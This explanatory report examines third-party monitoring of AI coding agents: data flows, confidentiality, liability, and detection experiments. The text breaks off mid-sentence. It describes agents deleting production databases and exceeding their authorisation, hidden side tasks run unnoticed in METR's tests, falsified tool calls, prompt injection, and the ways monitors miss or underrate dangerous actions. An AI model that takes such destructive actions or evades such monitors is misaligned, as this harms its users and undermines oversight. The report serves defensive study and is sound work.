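# Confidentiality, data access and liability in third-party monitoring of deployed AI agents

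## Who is involved when an outsider monitors AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling other software, and choosing each next step based on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that work this way on a programmer's own machine, sometimes for hours. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A purchasing agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and flags exceptions without human approval between steps has a lot of agency, while a program that scores an application for a person to decide on has very little.

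Many organisations that deploy agents, giving them real work and real access, also run a monitor. A monitor is software, usually itself an AI model, that reads what an agent does and scores it for danger. The company that makes the agent's model may offer one, and an outside firm, the monitoring provider, may sell another. Hiring the outside firm adds a second check on the agent, but it also gives another company access to some of the customer's most sensitive material.

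### The billing session

In this invented example, a software company's in-house billing system has started charging some clients twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens the billing module, which is proprietary source code. It then opens a configuration file to learn how the module connects to its database, and the file contains the database password. When the agent looks up one of the double charges, the database returns a client's name and email address. The agent decides to delete the database and rebuild it from a script. That would be reasonable on a test copy, but this is the production database, which is live and holds every client's account. The agent's next request is to run the command that deletes it.

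All of this goes into the transcript, the record of one agent session. Apollo Research's *Sessions and trajectories*, part of the manual for a monitor called Watcher, says the record includes the user's prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and the system prompt, which is the agent's standing instructions. The record also includes the developer's identity and usually the machine's name. A tool call is one action that the agent asks to take through a piece of software, and most of the confidential material comes from the results of these calls. In the billing session, the developer typed one harmless sentence, but the agent then opened files and ran a query, which added the code, the password and the client's details to the transcript without anyone deciding to disclose them.

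A deletion like this happened in April 2026, when a coding agent from the company Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The deletion also erased the latest backups because they were in the same storage volume. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted the founder as saying that three months of reservations were gone. Leib reported that PocketOS later recovered its data.

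### Stopping an action and reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can review an agent's actions before they run or after the session ends. In blocking review, software on the developer's machine or on the route to the model holds each tool call while the monitor scores it. The call then runs, is blocked, or waits for a person to decide. The agent is paused during scoring, so the monitor has only seconds. Reviewing the session afterwards allows slower and more capable models to read a long stretch of transcript. They can find problems that no single action would reveal, such as an agent drifting from its task or reporting a job finished when it isn't. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies do this with the agents they use in-house. A monitor flags suspicious transcripts, and people review them and decide how to respond.

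Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* assigns any single action that could do irreversible harm to blocking review, and patterns across many turns to trailing review. In the billing session, only blocking review can save the database. A review an hour later could explain how the company lost it and perhaps prompt someone to secure the backups.

The two kinds of review also raise different confidentiality issues. Later review requires someone to store a transcript. With blocking review, the provider could in principle discard what it read as soon as it has given its answer, although a provider that sells both kinds will have reasons to keep the record.

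### The parties and what they want

The customer is the organisation that uses the agents. It wants the work done quickly and without damage to its database, but having its own staff approve each action does not ensure that the database is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent until one permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% refused it. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, about 5% refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's own monitor, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, but Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use.

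The customer's employees would like fewer interruptions too, but they also have an interest in privacy that their employer may not share. A transcript shows what somebody asked, what they didn't know and how long they took, so a company that collects transcripts for security can later use them to judge productivity. Apollo Research's *Concepts* describes two protections in Watcher, both controlled by the employer. An organisation can withdraw its administrators' general right to read other people's sessions, after which a reader must usually request access to a single session, for at most eight hours. A developer can also exclude a directory from upload, but only if an administrator has enabled this.

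The model developer, the company that built the model the agent runs on, wants customers to trust the agent with longer tasks and is well placed to see what the agent does. OpenAI's *Tracing* explains that new sessions of agents built on its platform record each step, with inputs and outputs, by default. Anthropic studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

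Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is the monitoring provider in most of these examples. A provider wants logs as well as fees, because it improves its monitor by studying real failures. *Apollo's product vision* (2026) invites organisations with many agent logs to get in touch about analysing them together.

The provider relies on its own suppliers, namely the cloud company that hosts its servers, the service that handles logins and, most importantly, the companies whose models do the scoring. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo launched the current version of Watcher with a small OpenAI model to do the first sorting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to make the final decision. With those settings, a customer that runs Codex and hires Apollo sends parts of its Codex sessions to Anthropic, a company it may never have chosen to deal with.

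Two groups are affected but have no say in these arrangements. The first is people whose data the agent handles, such as the client whose name and email address appeared in the billing session. That client does not know about the agent or the firm that monitors it, and would presumably want the address shared no more than necessary. The second is people harmed by the agent's mistakes. PocketOS's direct customers, the car rental firms, could at least complain under a contract, but a traveller who reached the rental desk during those 30 hours had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor or any monitor that might have been running.

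### The nearest older trade

For decades, companies have hired managed security service providers to watch their computer systems for attacks, typically from an operations centre that serves many customers at once. The provider collects records from firewalls, servers and laptops, raises an alert when something looks like an intrusion, and sometimes has authority to disconnect an infected machine from the network. As in agent monitoring, an outsider gets deep access in order to watch for problems. If an intruder gets through, the provider and the customer argue about who should have noticed.

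An agent transcript routinely contains the substance of the work, whereas much of what a security provider collects describes activity, such as which account logged in, from where, and which program started. Some of the provider's tools also capture whole commands or files.

The monitor also has to make a different judgment from a security provider, which looks mainly for people without permission to be in a system. The agent in the billing session has permission and a valid password, so the monitor has to work out whether the developer wanted this particular deletion, which requires seeing some of the conversation. Anthropic found this difficult when it tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The monitor missed 17% of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses the company examined, the monitor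 had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the monitor treated that as permission to overwrite shared history.

### Why not use the model developer's monitor?

Auto mode is now the default on most of Anthropic's plans, and OpenAI offers an equivalent for Codex called Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. An outside provider therefore has to offer something these features lack.

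Apollo's most practical argument is that Watcher lets a company write one set of rules for all its agents. A company whose developers use Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot would otherwise write its rules three times, in three systems. Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* adds that the built-in modes leave control with the individual developer, while Watcher lets a security team set policy and lock it. This second argument is weaker now that Anthropic lets administrators fix the default mode for a whole organisation and add their own rules. The first is stronger, because a model developer has little reason to police its rivals' agents. However, a single policy does not cover all agents equally. By Apollo's account, Watcher checks every Claude Code tool call before the call runs, but only those Codex calls for which Codex itself seeks approval.

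Apollo also argues that different models have different blind spots, and that a model developer's monitor shares those of its agent. Good evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed models the same action either as new material from a user or as the model's own previous turn. The models rated the action safer when it appeared as their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction planted in text that the agent reads. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. Checking the action in a fresh conversation removes most of the bias, so fixing it doesn't require an outsider. Auto mode and Auto-review already use a separate model call for this check.

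Two models may still make the same mistakes for deeper reasons. Suppose a customer runs two monitors side by side, either of which can stop a command, and each misses a share $p$ of dangerous actions. If the correlation between their misses is $\rho$ (0 when the misses are unrelated, 1 when they always coincide), both miss with probability $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. With $p$ at 10%, two monitors with unrelated misses would let 1% of dangerous actions through. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product labels for online shops, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If the monitors' misses were correlated to the same degree, two from the same family would let about 5.8% through, and two from different families about 4.1%.

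A second monitor helps a good deal, and one from another model family helps somewhat more. The figures come from shop labels and could be quite different for coding agents. Other studies of AI judges also suggest that changing supplier may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information on language tests as two independent models would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model family alone did not explain which judges erred together.

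The benefit also depends on how the customer connects the models. Inside Watcher, the small model can approve a call by itself and passes the rest to the larger one. This saves money and time, but a dangerous command gets through if either model underrates the danger. Customers benefit from the models' different blind spots when they run Watcher alongside auto mode or Auto-review, as Apollo recommends.

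Independence is the hardest of the arguments to define precisely. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three counts: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor and the audited system share, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. An outside firm that the audited organisation pays gets a 2 for control, because a 3 requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor. With its default settings, Watcher would do worse on shared components when the agent is Claude Code, because a Claude model makes the final decision, though the customer can choose another model. Apollo also tests Anthropic's monitor and works with the teams behind both built-in products, so it has ties to the companies whose agents it watches.

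When the customer pays for the monitor, the conflict of interest may be smaller than in an ordinary audit, because a company that buys monitoring for its own protection wants to know about problems. If the results go to someone else, such as an insurer or a regulator, the customer has a reason to prefer a monitor that reports fewer problems.

### Another company with the logs

However, outside monitoring usually gives the customer's data to more companies. The model developer has already received the contents of the billing session, since its model did the work, so its own monitor need not add a recipient. An outside provider is usually a new recipient, and its suppliers may add several more. The provider then holds passwords and source code from many customers in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. A customer can avoid part of this risk by running the provider's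 software on its own systems, although the scoring may still rely on another company's model. If the monitor can block calls, the customer's work also depends on it. When the Watcher program on a developer's machine stops responding, calls that need a score wait, usually for about ten seconds, and then fail.

An outsider can provide some value without access to live logs. Apollo spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks planted in recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response. The monitor's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Every user of auto mode benefited without having to send Apollo a transcript. But a customer would not learn from this kind of testing that its own agent was about to delete its database.

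Somebody has to read the session as it happens, so the first question is what the monitoring provider needs to see. In a billing session, for example, the command may show that the agent is trying to delete a database, and the developer's request may show that nobody asked for it. Whether the database is live or a test copy may appear only in the configuration file, a few lines from the password, so a customer that hides the file to protect the password may also hide this information. The customer could instead tell the provider in advance which systems are live, as long as somebody keeps the list up to date.

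The other question is who pays if the provider misses the deletion. The monitor might fail to flag the command, underestimate its risk, or flag it without alerting the right person in time. The clients will first seek compensation from the company that billed them. That company may then seek compensation from the provider, under a contract that probably limits what it can recover, or from the developer of the model that proposed the deletion. Both can reply that the company left the password to its live database in a file that the agent could open.

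## What monitoring products collect and where the data goes

Apollo's public documentation is detailed enough to trace the billing session through Watcher. Watcher decides whether each tool call may run and, separately, records the conversation. A routine decision requires little more than the text of the command, but the record contains almost everything the agent saw, including files it opened without any model checking the request.

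### How Watcher decides on a tool call

An administrator installs Watcher's client program on each developer's machine. The client adds hooks, which are small commands that the coding agent runs at set moments. Apollo Research lists these moments as the start and end of a session and each user prompt, tool use and permission request. The hooks let the client hold a tool call for blocking review.

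Fixed rules check each action first, without using an AI model. They compare the tool's name and the text of the command or file path with patterns stored on the machine. By default, they approve tools that only read and routine commands such as `git status`. Apollo Research found that this stage settled 55% of actions in its internal traffic. The rules would also let the agent in the billing session open the billing module and the configuration file with the password. Apollo's scoring guide rates reading a credentials file at 5 out of 10 when the task gives no reason for it, but reads that the rules approve never reach the models that use the guide.

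If the rules don't settle a call, it goes to the Watcher server, which sends it to a small, cheap model for triage, currently OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. This model now seems to receive more text than it used to. In an early version, it received only the user's last message, according to Apollo Research's *Monitor Your Coding Agents Without Slowing Them Down*. According to Apollo Research's *Security*, part of the current manual, grading now uses an excerpt from the transcript, and Watcher writes most of its session summaries by sending the triage request again with a different instruction. An excerpt used to summarize a session presumably contains much more than one message.

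About 6% of all actions go on to the larger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It reads more of the transcript, along with the triage model's assessment and a history of what the developer recently approved or refused, then scores the call from 1 to 10. Apollo gives the unrecoverable destruction of production data as one example of a 9. Watcher should therefore stop the deletion in the billing session at this stage, provided the model detects that the database is live.

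The customer can list its live databases in a written policy for the whole organisation. Apollo Research calls this policy custom instructions, and both the triage model and the larger model apply it. The models then no longer need the configuration file to recognise a live database, but the AI companies that run them receive a short list of the customer's most important systems.

Watcher scores a call before it runs, so the scoring request cannot include the call's result. The triage model scores the agent's database query before the query retrieves the client's name and email address. These details enter the transcript once the query has run, and the next scoring request can include them.

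Suppose a session has 200 tool calls that divide in the same proportions as Apollo's own. The rules settle 110, OpenAI receives material about the other 90, and Anthropic receives material about 12 of those 90. Anthropic may still learn a lot from 12 requests, because each one includes earlier parts of the conversation. Apollo has experimented with leaving out tool results, which make up most of the text in a transcript. However, its manual lists tool results among the material that grading sends to AI companies, without distinguishing between stages.

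The last stage reviews the whole session. GPT-6 Luna writes a short summary and updates it as the session continues. Once the agent has been inactive for an hour, a more thorough check called Deep Review sends the session to another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra. If Terra's content filter blocks the material, Watcher sends it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 instead, so a second company can receive the session.

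Apollo Research explains that Watcher schedules a Deep Review only if the larger model scored at least one call in the session at 7 or more. An earlier product page described periodic scoring of sessions for several kinds of failure. With the narrower trigger, fewer whole sessions go to OpenAI. However, an agent could drift from its task through a series of harmless-looking commands, and the session would get only a summary unless someone asks for a report or the customer sets up its own grader.

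### What the record contains

The client uploads the conversation after tool calls and at the end of each of the agent's turns, regardless of which stage made the decision. The billing module and the database password therefore reach the Watcher server even though the rules approved both reads on the developer's machine. According to Apollo Research's *Client*, Watcher keeps only the first 75,000 and last 25,000 characters of any result longer than 100,000 characters. A configuration file is far shorter, so the server would store all of it.

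When a developer has signed in, the Watcher client reports to the server every 15 minutes with the time the machine last started. On a Mac, it also reports when the machine goes to sleep or wakes. An employer could use these reports to estimate when someone opened and closed a laptop, although they contain no prompts or file names and Watcher deletes most of them after about eight days. Watcher does not record the screen, keystrokes or what the developer does outside the agent.

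When a developer excludes a directory from upload, the server still receives the tool name, the time and some identifiers for each Claude Code or Codex call that the client observed there. For example, these records would show that the agent ran a shell command at 2:05, but not that the command deleted a database.

An organisation can also collect sessions without installing anything on laptops, by routing its agents' requests through a gateway, a server between the agents and the models, and connecting Watcher to it. The networking company Tailscale sells one such gateway, Aperture, which collects agent logs across an organisation. A gateway receives what the agent sends to the model, including earlier messages and tool results, but usually not the name of the developer's machine. A customer that uses both the client and Aperture may store two copies of a conversation, each containing the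 password. Apollo Research says Watcher merges the copies for display.

### Hosted by Apollo or by the customer

The quickest way to install Watcher connects it to Apollo's cloud for grading and session history, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. Apollo then receives every transcript. Apollo Research's *Terms of Service* list its sub-processors, the other companies to which Apollo passes personal data. Amazon hosts the servers and database in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade the agent's behaviour in the United States.

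Apollo's list of sub-processors still includes Google, although the current default models come only from OpenAI and Anthropic. The list therefore shows which companies may receive data, but a customer cannot tell from it which ones do. Apollo promises 14 days' notice before it engages a new sub-processor, but it would not have to give notice of a switch between companies already on the list.

WorkOS, the service that handles logins to Apollo's cloud, is missing from the list, possibly because Apollo treats users' contact details as data it controls in its own right and lists only companies that handle data on the customer's behalf. A customer would still have to ask Apollo to find out everyone who receives its employees' details.

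The terms also bar customers from submitting health data or other especially sensitive personal data without Apollo's written consent. A customer may submit such data without knowing it. For example, a developer at a clinic could ask an agent to fix an appointment system, and the agent could bring patients' records into the transcript by running one query.

In the self-hosted version, the customer runs the server and database on its own systems. Apollo Research's *Hand more work to AI agents, securely* reports that most teams choose this version. Developers' machines upload to the customer's server, which calls the AI companies using the customer's own account credentials. The software sends Apollo no usage statistics or error reports.

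| Item from the billing session | Who receives it if Apollo hosts Watcher | Who receives it if the customer hosts Watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transcript, with the code, the password and the client's details | Apollo, and Amazon as its host | The customer, and its cloud company if it uses one |
| Excerpts for scoring and summaries | OpenAI and Anthropic, and possibly Google | OpenAI and Anthropic by default |
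| Session for Deep Review | The same AI companies | OpenAI, or Anthropic if OpenAI's model refuses |
| Developer's sign-in details | Apollo and WorkOS | WorkOS, or only the customer if it manages sign-in itself |
| Alert about the deletion | Slack, if an administrator connects it | Slack, if an administrator connects it |
| Statistics about use of the product | Apollo | No outside company |

Slack alerts can contain the command and passages from the transcript. Watcher removes credentials in common formats before sending an alert, though an unusual password could get through. Anyone in the Slack channel can read the alert, including people who do not have permission to open the session in Watcher. Apollo's manual describes removing credentials from Slack messages and from files that customers send to support, but does not mention it for grading.

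When Apollo introduced Watcher in February 2026, it advertised that customers could choose where to run the monitor, "ensuring sensitive agent logs never leave your control" (Apollo Research, *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). But with the default models, parts of those logs leave the customer's systems whenever a call has to be scored. These models require keys from two outside companies, which receive session content. An undated product page listed Anthropic and Google, and the current manual lists OpenAI and Anthropic.

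The claim is true in a weaker sense, because the customer chooses the AI companies, holds the accounts and agrees to their terms for handling the data. Apollo now makes a narrower promise, that no session data reaches Apollo unless the customer chooses to share it. This is consistent with the manual, and a self-hosting customer can also test the promise by watching which outside addresses its server contacts.

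Self-hosted Watcher usually shares the session with one more AI company, which is OpenAI if the developer used Claude Code and Anthropic if the developer used Codex. The hosted version also shares it with Apollo and Amazon, and possibly Google. A company that already uses both agents gains no new supplier by self-hosting Watcher, but each supplier receives sessions that would otherwise have gone only to its rival.

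To keep every log on its own systems, the customer would have to run the grading model there too. Apollo Research offers to connect such models for enterprise customers, but warns that models other than its defaults may perform worse. According to Apollo's *Custom grader*, the standard self-hosted package passes on keys only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so models from other providers need further setup.

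Self-hosting also makes the customer responsible for deletion. Self-hosted Watcher keeps sessions indefinitely by default, but an administrator can set it to delete their content after 7 to 365 days of inactivity. This does not delete the graders' explanations or the text of past alerts, so if an explanation quoted the database password, the password would remain after the transcript was deleted. For the hosted version, Apollo commits to deleting personal data it holds on the customer's behalf within 30 business days of the service ending.

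### Logs that the agents export themselves

A customer can get logs without Watcher because agent makers build an export into their products. Most use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records of what software does to a server the customer chooses. The export reports events but does not pause calls for approval, so it suits later review.

Anthropic explains that the export in Claude Code is off until someone turns it on. When it is on, its traces link each prompt to the tool calls that followed, but they hide the most revealing parts by default. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes separate switches for the text of prompts, the details of tool calls and the content of tool calls. With all three off, the trace of the billing session would show that the agent used its shell tool several times, but a reviewer could not tell the deletion from a command that lists files.

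Even with the content switch on, Claude Code exports no output for a tool call that ends in an error, so a reviewer would not see the message an agent received when it tried and failed to reach something. Anthropic prevents a project's own settings files from turning the export on or choosing where it goes. Otherwise, an attacker could plant such a file in shared code and have developers' sessions sent to a server the attacker chose.

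Codex also exports nothing by default, and *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that keeps prompt text hidden once export is on. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lists tool results among the events Codex can export, and these events include each call's arguments and output. A company that turned on export and left prompts hidden could therefore send out the password while withholding the developer's harmless request to fix the billing system. OpenAI also makes Codex activity logs available to enterprise and education customers through a separate compliance service.

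By default, OpenAI's platform records traces of the agents that customers build on it, and customers can download these traces. The traces include the work of any subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts.

Other monitoring companies build on these exports, and their installers can turn on settings that the agent maker left off. The setup program from LangWatch, which sells software for recording and analysing what AI systems do, turns on four Claude Code settings that add content to the export, including the text of every prompt and the details of each tool call. LangWatch says it does this because the content makes a trace worth reading. A security team that had read only Anthropic's manual might assume this material was still hidden.

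Fiddler, another monitoring company, receives Claude Code's traces directly. It always sees tool names, but sees prompts only if the customer turns them on. Fiddler says the model's replies and the tools' inputs and outputs are unavailable in these traces. Anthropic's manual now documents a way to include tool content, so the limit on that content may be out of date. A customer comparing these companies with Apollo should ask which fields each one receives, because Watcher's client uploads the full conversation without any of these switches.

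### Whether anyone outside sees the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply or act, and this text could help a monitor considerably. An agent that deletes a live database after mistaking it for a test copy runs the same command as an agent that knows the database is live, and the difference may appear only in the reasoning. But a model developer has a commercial reason to withhold the text, because a rival could use it to train a competing model.

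Apollo tells customers that each Watcher session records how the agent reasoned. Its manual says a session contains prompts, replies, the system prompt and tool calls with their results, but doesn't list reasoning separately. It is unclear whether customers receive the model's raw reasoning, a summary of it, or only what the agent tells the user as it works. Watcher's client copies the agent's own transcript, so it can't capture reasoning that the agent maker leaves out of it.

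OpenAI says that Auto-review, its built-in reviewer for Codex, reads user messages, relevant tool calls and results, and "surfaced assistant updates", which appear to be the messages that the agent shows to the user. If so, even OpenAI's own monitor works without the model's raw reasoning. The events that Codex exports can include the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model spent on reasoning, but a monitor can't use that number to work out what the model was thinking. Customers can most easily check whether the reasoning is collected by running a test session and looking at the stored record.

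### What the documents leave open

Product documents describe how software should behave under its default settings, and those settings change. Within one year, Apollo published different descriptions of which companies grade a session and how much the triage model reads.

Apollo's terms restrict confidential information to staff who need it and allow the company to use customers' data to diagnose faults, but they do not show how many employees can open a hosted transcript or how often anyone does. The self-hosted version of Watcher logs everyone who reads another user's session, but the customer has to check the log. A customer of the hosted version can normally audit Apollo's handling of personal data once a year, at its own expense, with 30 business days' notice. The audit excludes other companies' systems, so it would not cover the AI companies that grade the sessions.

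When deciding what to share, a customer therefore has to weigh what the monitor could do with each kind of data against what a stranger could learn from it. In the billing session, the monitor does not need the client's email address, but the address is in the same command output that might have shown the agent which database it was using.

| Type of data | Failure it helps detect | Secret it may expose |
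|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as the time, user, machine and tool name | Use of an agent that the company has not approved, or a machine where monitoring has stopped | Employees' identities and working hours |
| Commands | Deletion of a database, or an upload of files to an outside address | Names of internal servers, and passwords typed into a command |
| Command output | Malicious instructions in text that the agent read, or a false report that tests passed | Clients' personal data, and passwords that a program printed |
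| Code | A new security flaw, or changes outside the task | Proprietary methods, and keys stored in files |
| Prompts | An action that the user never requested | Unannounced plans, and what an employee does not know |
| Reasoning | A mistaken belief behind an action, or a plan to avoid a check | Anything the agent has read and repeated, and the model developer's own techniques |

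## Experiments on how detection depends on what the monitor sees

Researchers can test whether a monitor needs a certain kind of data by running it on the same sessions with and without that data. Each run produces a catch rate, the share of dangerous actions or sessions that the monitor flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless ones that it flags. Making a monitor flag more readily usually raises both rates, so a catch rate means little on its own.

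AI companies publish few comparisons of how detection changes with what the monitor sees. GovAI reviewed what Anthropic and OpenAI report about monitoring their in-house agents and concluded that outsiders could not judge from this information how well the monitoring works. Most of the useful results come from research published in 2026.

### The agent's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, pointed out that models often describe their misbehaviour in their reasoning, for example when they exploit a flaw in their training. It cited a 2025 OpenAI study to argue that a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than a monitor that reads only actions.

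METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how detection depends on what the monitor sees, using reasoning that OpenAI supplied. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), each agent received an ordinary task and a second task to carry out unnoticed, such as installing a package with a severe known vulnerability. METR told the monitor only about the ordinary task, and the monitor estimated the probability that the agent was also doing something else. The study used six ordinary tasks and nine hidden ones. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

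When the agent was GPT-5, monitors caught an average of 52% of the successful hidden tasks when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain, but the monitors also had less room to improve. A customer that receives summaries therefore can't assume it would get the improvement seen with GPT-5.

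These figures are rough. Each threshold comes from about six innocent runs, and METR reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, then corrected it to 28. The agents also had instructions to hide something, whereas the agent in the billing session would be making an honest mistake, so its reasoning might help a monitor more or less than these tests suggest.

METR also could not get access to the reasoning under zero data retention, an agreement that a service deletes a customer's inputs and outputs once it has answered each request. For those runs, it therefore used only tasks that were already public. A customer with private code could not avoid the confidentiality problem this way.

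### Messages, tool results and written rules

Anthropic and Apollo disagree about how much of the conversation a monitor should read. Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. Anthropic found that adding both lowered the monitor's performance on 52 real cases of overstepping. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent fewer chances to persuade the monitor to approve an action. The monitor missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

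With the inputs Anthropic chose, the monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. It also missed 17% of the real cases, but there were so few of these that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Apollo Research found that showing the monitor more of the session almost always helped. Removing the agent's messages made Watcher less accurate, while removing tool results reduced its accuracy only slightly and saved a lot of money. Neither company published figures for these comparisons, and their test cases differed. But both found that a monitor can work well without tool results, which hold most of the secrets in the billing session.

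An experiment by university researchers suggests that a monitor often needs a clear rule more than extra data. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 227 actions that coding agents had proposed, 143 of which went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Nine models judged the same actions with different amounts of information. The researchers then repeated the test after adding a sentence to each request that stated what the agent could touch. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment belonging to a particular user and project.

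| What the models read | Missed without a written rule | Missed with a written rule |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current details of the target, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

Without a rule, the additional data did not reduce misses overall, although it reduced false alarms from 25% to 16%. With all the data, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. The rule alone reduced false alarms to 9%.

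Yang and colleagues explain that 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Learning that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a monitor that hasn't been told colleagues' files are off limits. When the models were given the rule, tool results helped them apply it. For example, some commands identified the job to cancel only by its number. With the rule but no tool results, the models missed 60% of the wrongful cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both.

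In the billing session, giving the monitor a rule against deleting the production database would reveal very little and might help more than sending it another hundred lines of output. The monitor would still need information linking the address in the command to that database, such as a list of live systems. The researchers derived the experiment's rules from the answer key, so a real customer's rules would probably work less well.

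### Single actions and whole sessions

*SafetyDrift* (2026) tested monitors on 72 agent sessions, 38 of which contained a violation. An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe sessions. When it saw a window of three steps, it caught 57.9% and raised false alarms in 47.1%. The difference is two more violations caught and three more false alarms, which could easily be chance. Three steps are a small part of a long session, so the result is weak evidence about whole-session review.

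A monitor can read a whole session and still underestimate how serious a problem is. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored 2,904 complete coding sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures. In one session, the user asked the agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. Apollo's reference score was 8 out of 10. GPT-5.5 gave the session a 7, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 2. With an alert threshold of 6, neither Claude model would have raised an alert, even though Sonnet 4.6 had identified the violation.

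The reference scores also came from AI models, so the study measures agreement with Apollo's grading process. Apollo's researchers agreed with that process in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. Nearly every model scored unwanted deletions more accurately than other failures, which is encouraging for the billing session.

### Metadata, system records and redacted text

Studies of metadata often report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

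In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, and tested them on tasks they had not seen. A detector given metadata, such as tool names and the length of each result, scored 0.64. The same type of detector scored 0.917 when given the text of tool calls and results, catching 77% of attacks with false alarms in 11% of harmless sessions. However, the attacks worked by changing that text, so metadata was unlikely to reveal them. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the text-based detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

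Counts of activity can be more informative when an attack makes the computer do something unusual. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the agent's transcript and list of tools for 4,047 sessions, and separately recorded its system calls. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. A detector that used only counts and rates of system calls scored 0.75 on kinds of attack absent from its training, and 0.85 when similar counts from the transcript were added. A customer could calculate such counts on its own machines and send the provider only the numbers.

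System calls can also reveal actions that the transcript omits. When a compromised tool secretly copied credentials into a log, detectors using the transcript averaged 0.586, little better than guessing, while those using system calls averaged 0.976. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face in which agents falsified their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. But counts of system calls would probably not help protect the billing database, because deleting a live database and deleting a test copy produce much the same activity.

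Few researchers have measured how much redaction worsens a monitor's detection. King and colleagues ran some tests with identifiers redacted. Their count-based detectors never use names, so consistently replacing one name with another would not change those scores. Such replacements could have a much larger effect on an AI model that reads the text.

Two other studies measured related effects. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) redacted what coding agents themselves could read. Generic redaction cut the agents' success rate to 2.5%. Success stayed close to normal when they replaced file paths with labelled placeholders and passwords with realistic fakes, and tracked repeated references through the session. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that removing names, email addresses and phone numbers barely affected a method for tracing which of several agents had written a passage.

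Neither study reports how many more dangerous actions a monitor misses after redaction, which is what a customer needs to know. The *SlotGuard* result does suggest that it is sensible to replace every mention of the same item with the same placeholder. A monitor could then still connect a command deleting the billing database with the file that describes the database as live, which it could not do if each mention were left blank.

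### How many alerts and misses to expect

Apollo advertises that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless tool calls. Suppose a customer's agents take a million harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones. Watcher would catch about 93 of the dangerous actions and miss about 7. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 10,000 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real would be

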